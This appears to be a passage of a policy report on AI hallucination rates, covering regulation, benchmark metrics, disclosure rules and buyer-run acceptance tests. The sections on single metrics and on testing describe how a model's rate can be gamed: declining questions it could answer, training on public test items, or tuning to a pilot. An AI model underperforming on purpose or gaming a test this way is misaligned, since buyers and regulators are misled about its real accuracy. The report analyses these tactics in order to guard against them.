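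If they do follow it, the size of the audience will matter more than the rate. Google says 2.5 billion people use AI Overviews each month, according to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*. If each of them saw one overview a month and only 1 in 100,000 contained a harmful falsehood, that would be 25,000 harmful falsehoods a month. Not all would injure someone's reputation, but the low rate would not lessen the harm to the people affected.

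Voss also cites a public tracker that had found 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. The rise could come from lawyers using AI more, judges checking more citations, or better reporting. Calculating a hallucination rate from this count would require the number of filings that lawyers prepared with AI, which nobody appears to collect.

Two attorneys had to pay more than $110,000 after submitting 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. Deloitte Australia refunded part of the roughly AU$440,000 price of a government report after readers found made-up academic references in it. As Voss describes these cases, neither penalty depended on how often the tool made such errors. A professional who relies on a vendor's hallucination rate still has to check each document.

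### What the rules ask for

The European Union, the US government and the US standards agency have addressed the accuracy of AI output. None of the texts in the next table sets a maximum hallucination rate.

| Text | What it asks for | Definition of hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use | None |
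| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) | Developers who sign it consider a tendency to hallucinate when identifying systemic risks | None |
| Generative AI profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2024) | Voluntary steps for managing risks | Yes, under the name "confabulation" |
| US executive order on federal purchases of language models (July 2025) | Models answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty | None |

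The AI Act comes closest to requiring a published rate, but the provider chooses the metric. A company that sells a system for screening job applicants could declare the share of claims that are false, the share of reports with a serious error, or another measure of accuracy. The Act requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, so a common metric may come later. The duty to declare accuracy applies to high-risk systems. A general chatbot is not automatically high-risk, so many products with the best-known hallucination rates may be exempt.

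The Act as passed in 2024 set these duties to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A buyer who wants to rely on the declaration needs to know which date applies to the system, but can ask for the same information in the contract before then.

NIST's definition of "confabulation" covers confidently stated content that is false and may mislead users, as well as output that diverges from the prompt or other input or contradicts what the model said earlier. It therefore includes both factuality and faithfulness errors. Kim and colleagues use the word much more narrowly, for a question that a model gets wrong without any sign of doubt, however the question is phrased. A contract that simply forbids "confabulation" would leave room for a dispute over which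 meaning applies.

The US executive order calls for models to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This covers gaps in the evidence but not gaps in a model's knowledge. If a model wrongly guesses the boiling point of a chemical that every handbook lists, the clause doesn't apply, because the evidence is complete and consistent. The guess would still violate the order's separate requirement of truthfulness, but the order doesn't specify how many wrong guesses are too many. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write the order's principles into their contracts and to obtain documents such as model cards. An agency that wants an enforceable limit has to add its own test and threshold.

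### Requiring one metric for everyone

A government could require every vendor to report the same hallucination rate on the same test, much as carmakers report fuel economy from a standard driving cycle. Vendors could no longer choose a test after seeing the results, and buyers could compare products without reading the methods. This would help because almost none of the rates developers publish today are comparable.

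Any single metric favors some kinds of behavior over others. If a regulator capped AA-Omniscience's published rate at 10%, Argon would pass at 4% and Carbon would fail at 11%. But many users would prefer Carbon, because for every 100 questions it gives 10 more correct answers than Argon and only two or three more wrong ones.

Google could also get Carbon under the cap without removing any errors. Of every 100 questions, Carbon fails to answer 42 correctly, including between four and five that it answers wrongly. If it declined four questions that it would have answered correctly, the denominator would rise from 42 to 46 and the rate would fall to 10%. Users would get four fewer correct answers and as many false ones as before. A cap on the share of all questions answered wrongly would prevent this, but a vendor could satisfy it by declining nearly everything.

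Faulty test questions could also make a model fail a legal limit on hallucination. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used benchmarks, from 2% of one mathematics test to 42% of another. Such faults distort the rates of cautious models most. Argon, for example, answers only about 2% of questions wrongly, so errors in the test could put it over the limit.

Correcting and replacing questions would help, but old and new results would no longer be comparable, as the change in Argon's rate shows. Keeping the questions fixed would give developers time to train on them. A regulator could detect this by publishing some questions and keeping others secret. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, Net Scores on the public and secret questions differed by only 0.2 points on average at launch. If a later model scored much higher on the public questions, its developer probably trained on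 them, deliberately or not.

A standard test is therefore useful as one reference point among several, but a poor basis for a legal limit on every product.

### Requiring vendors to disclose the definition

The Pieces settlement and, in part, the AI Act rely on disclosure. This approach suits products as different as a hospital scribe and a legal research tool, because each vendor can use the measure that fits its product. It also places little burden on vendors, because a vendor that has calculated a rate already knows the formula and can describe the test without releasing the questions.

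Artificial Analysis prints the formula for its hallucination rate on the same page as the results, but some writers still misread them. A definition on a methods page is of little use once the number appears elsewhere without it. It is better to put the denominator in the claim itself, as in "a wrong answer to 11% of the questions it did not get right", which few people would mistake for a share of all questions.

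A vendor can also disclose a definition chosen for its flattering result. In the earlier example of severity thresholds, where the same output had error rates from 33% down to 0.04%, a vendor could advertise the 0.04% figure, explain exactly what it meant, and comply with a disclosure rule. LexisNexis's promise about "linked legal citations" was similarly precise, but a lawyer could still overlook how little it covered.

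Requiring vendors to publish the counts behind a rate would make this harder. A reader can calculate every rate in the AA-Omniscience family from the numbers of correct, partial, incorrect and declined answers. For longer documents, the vendor could publish the number of documents, claims, false claims and serious errors. It should also fix the definition before running the test and publish the result whatever it is, so that it can't run ten tests and advertise only the best one.

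Disclosure with counts seems the best of these options as a general legal minimum. With it, Texas hospitals would have known what Pieces had counted and how many cases it had checked, though not whether their summaries were safe.

### Testing on the buyer's own task

A hospital that buys software to summarize its records wants to know how often the software will be wrong about its own patients, and a test on those records measures this directly. Public benchmarks rarely match a buyer's work that closely, even when they cover the right profession. The Harvey test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs has 120 tasks in 24 areas of practice, an average of five per area, so only about five are likely to be relevant to a firm that handles only patents.

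The amount of checking depends mostly on how low a rate the buyer wants to confirm. By the formula above, ruling out a rate of 2% requires checking about 150 outputs and finding no errors, but ruling out 0.1% requires 3,000. An ordinary hospital could not confirm the rate that Pieces advertised, but it could find out whether serious errors were common.

A contract can make passing such a test a condition of purchase. Suppose a hospital wants to reject any system that makes a serious error in 2% or more of summaries. It has doctors check 300 summaries and accepts the system if they find at most two with a serious error. A system with a true rate of exactly 2% would pass only about 6% of the time, but one with a true rate of 0.5% would fail about 19% of the time. A larger sample would reduce both risks, so the hospital and the vendor have a reason to share the cost of checking more summaries.

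Vendors can influence this kind of test by running the trial with more computing time than customers will normally get, correcting errors by hand during the pilot, or learning the test cases and tuning the system to them. If a vendor chooses and pays the auditor, which the alternative in the Pieces settlement appears to allow, the auditor has a reason to keep the vendor happy. A vendor can also refuse access, as Thomson Reuters did when the Stanford researchers first asked for its Westlaw tool. The buyer should therefore choose the cases and keep them secret, use an ordinary customer account, and repeat part of the test after the purchase.

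Small buyers can't afford much of this. Groups such as hospital associations could share the work, but as more buyers use the same cases, the test becomes more like a public benchmark and easier to leak. The charity Full Fact runs another kind of independent test. It tests leading models daily and plans to publish its results in full so that institutions can hold developers to account. But its questions are about public life, and a hospital could learn almost nothing about a model's accuracy on drug doses from its good answers on voter ID.

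The buyer's own test is worth the expense when an error could injure someone. A clear disclosure and a few weeks of ordinary use should be enough for an office that wants help drafting emails.

### What a claim has to state

A claim about a hallucination rate should give a reader enough information to recalculate the number and decide whether it applies. That takes eight items:

1. The exact model or product, the date, the reasoning setting, and any search tools or documents it could use.
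2. The name and version of the test, the number of questions or documents, and how the tester chose them.
3. What the tester checked the output against, and what counted as a hallucination. If the rate covers only serious ones, the definition of "serious" belongs here.
4. The unit, such as a claim, an answer or a whole document.
5. The counts in the numerator and denominator, including where refusals, hedged answers and partial answers went.
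6. The omission rate, or a statement that the test did not measure omissions.
7. Who or what judged the output, and how often that judge misses hallucinations or raises false alarms on similar material.
8. The margin of error, and who ran and paid for the test.

Pieces' "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 came with almost none of the information this standard requires. The company later gave Healthcare Dive a description of its method that covers part of the seventh item, but not how often the flagging model missed an error.

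The claim about Gemini 4 Carbon is easier to repair, because Artificial Analysis has published most of the information. The original was that Carbon hallucinated "at 4.2% on factual questions". A version that a reader could check would be:

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis tested Gemini 4 Carbon, at high reasoning effort and without tools, on the 3,000 short factual questions in AA-Omniscience v1.1. Carbon answered 58% correctly and about 5% incorrectly, and declined or only partly answered the other 37%. Its published hallucination rate of 11% (margin of error about 2 points) is the share of wrong answers among the roughly 1,260 questions it did not answer correctly. The model was told that admitting ignorance was better than answering wrongly. An OpenAI model compared each answer with a reference answer. The test did not measure omissions in longer answers or faithfulness to documents.

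The percentages are rounded, and the margin of error is a new calculation that treats the questions as independent. The checklist is still missing the exact counts and the judge's error rate on this test.

The full version is too long for a headline or an advertisement, but a vendor could print "Carbon gave wrong answers to about 5% of 3,000 factual questions and declined or partly answered 37%" and link to the rest. That sentence would fit in most headlines and advertisements, and it includes the two facts that the original left out.
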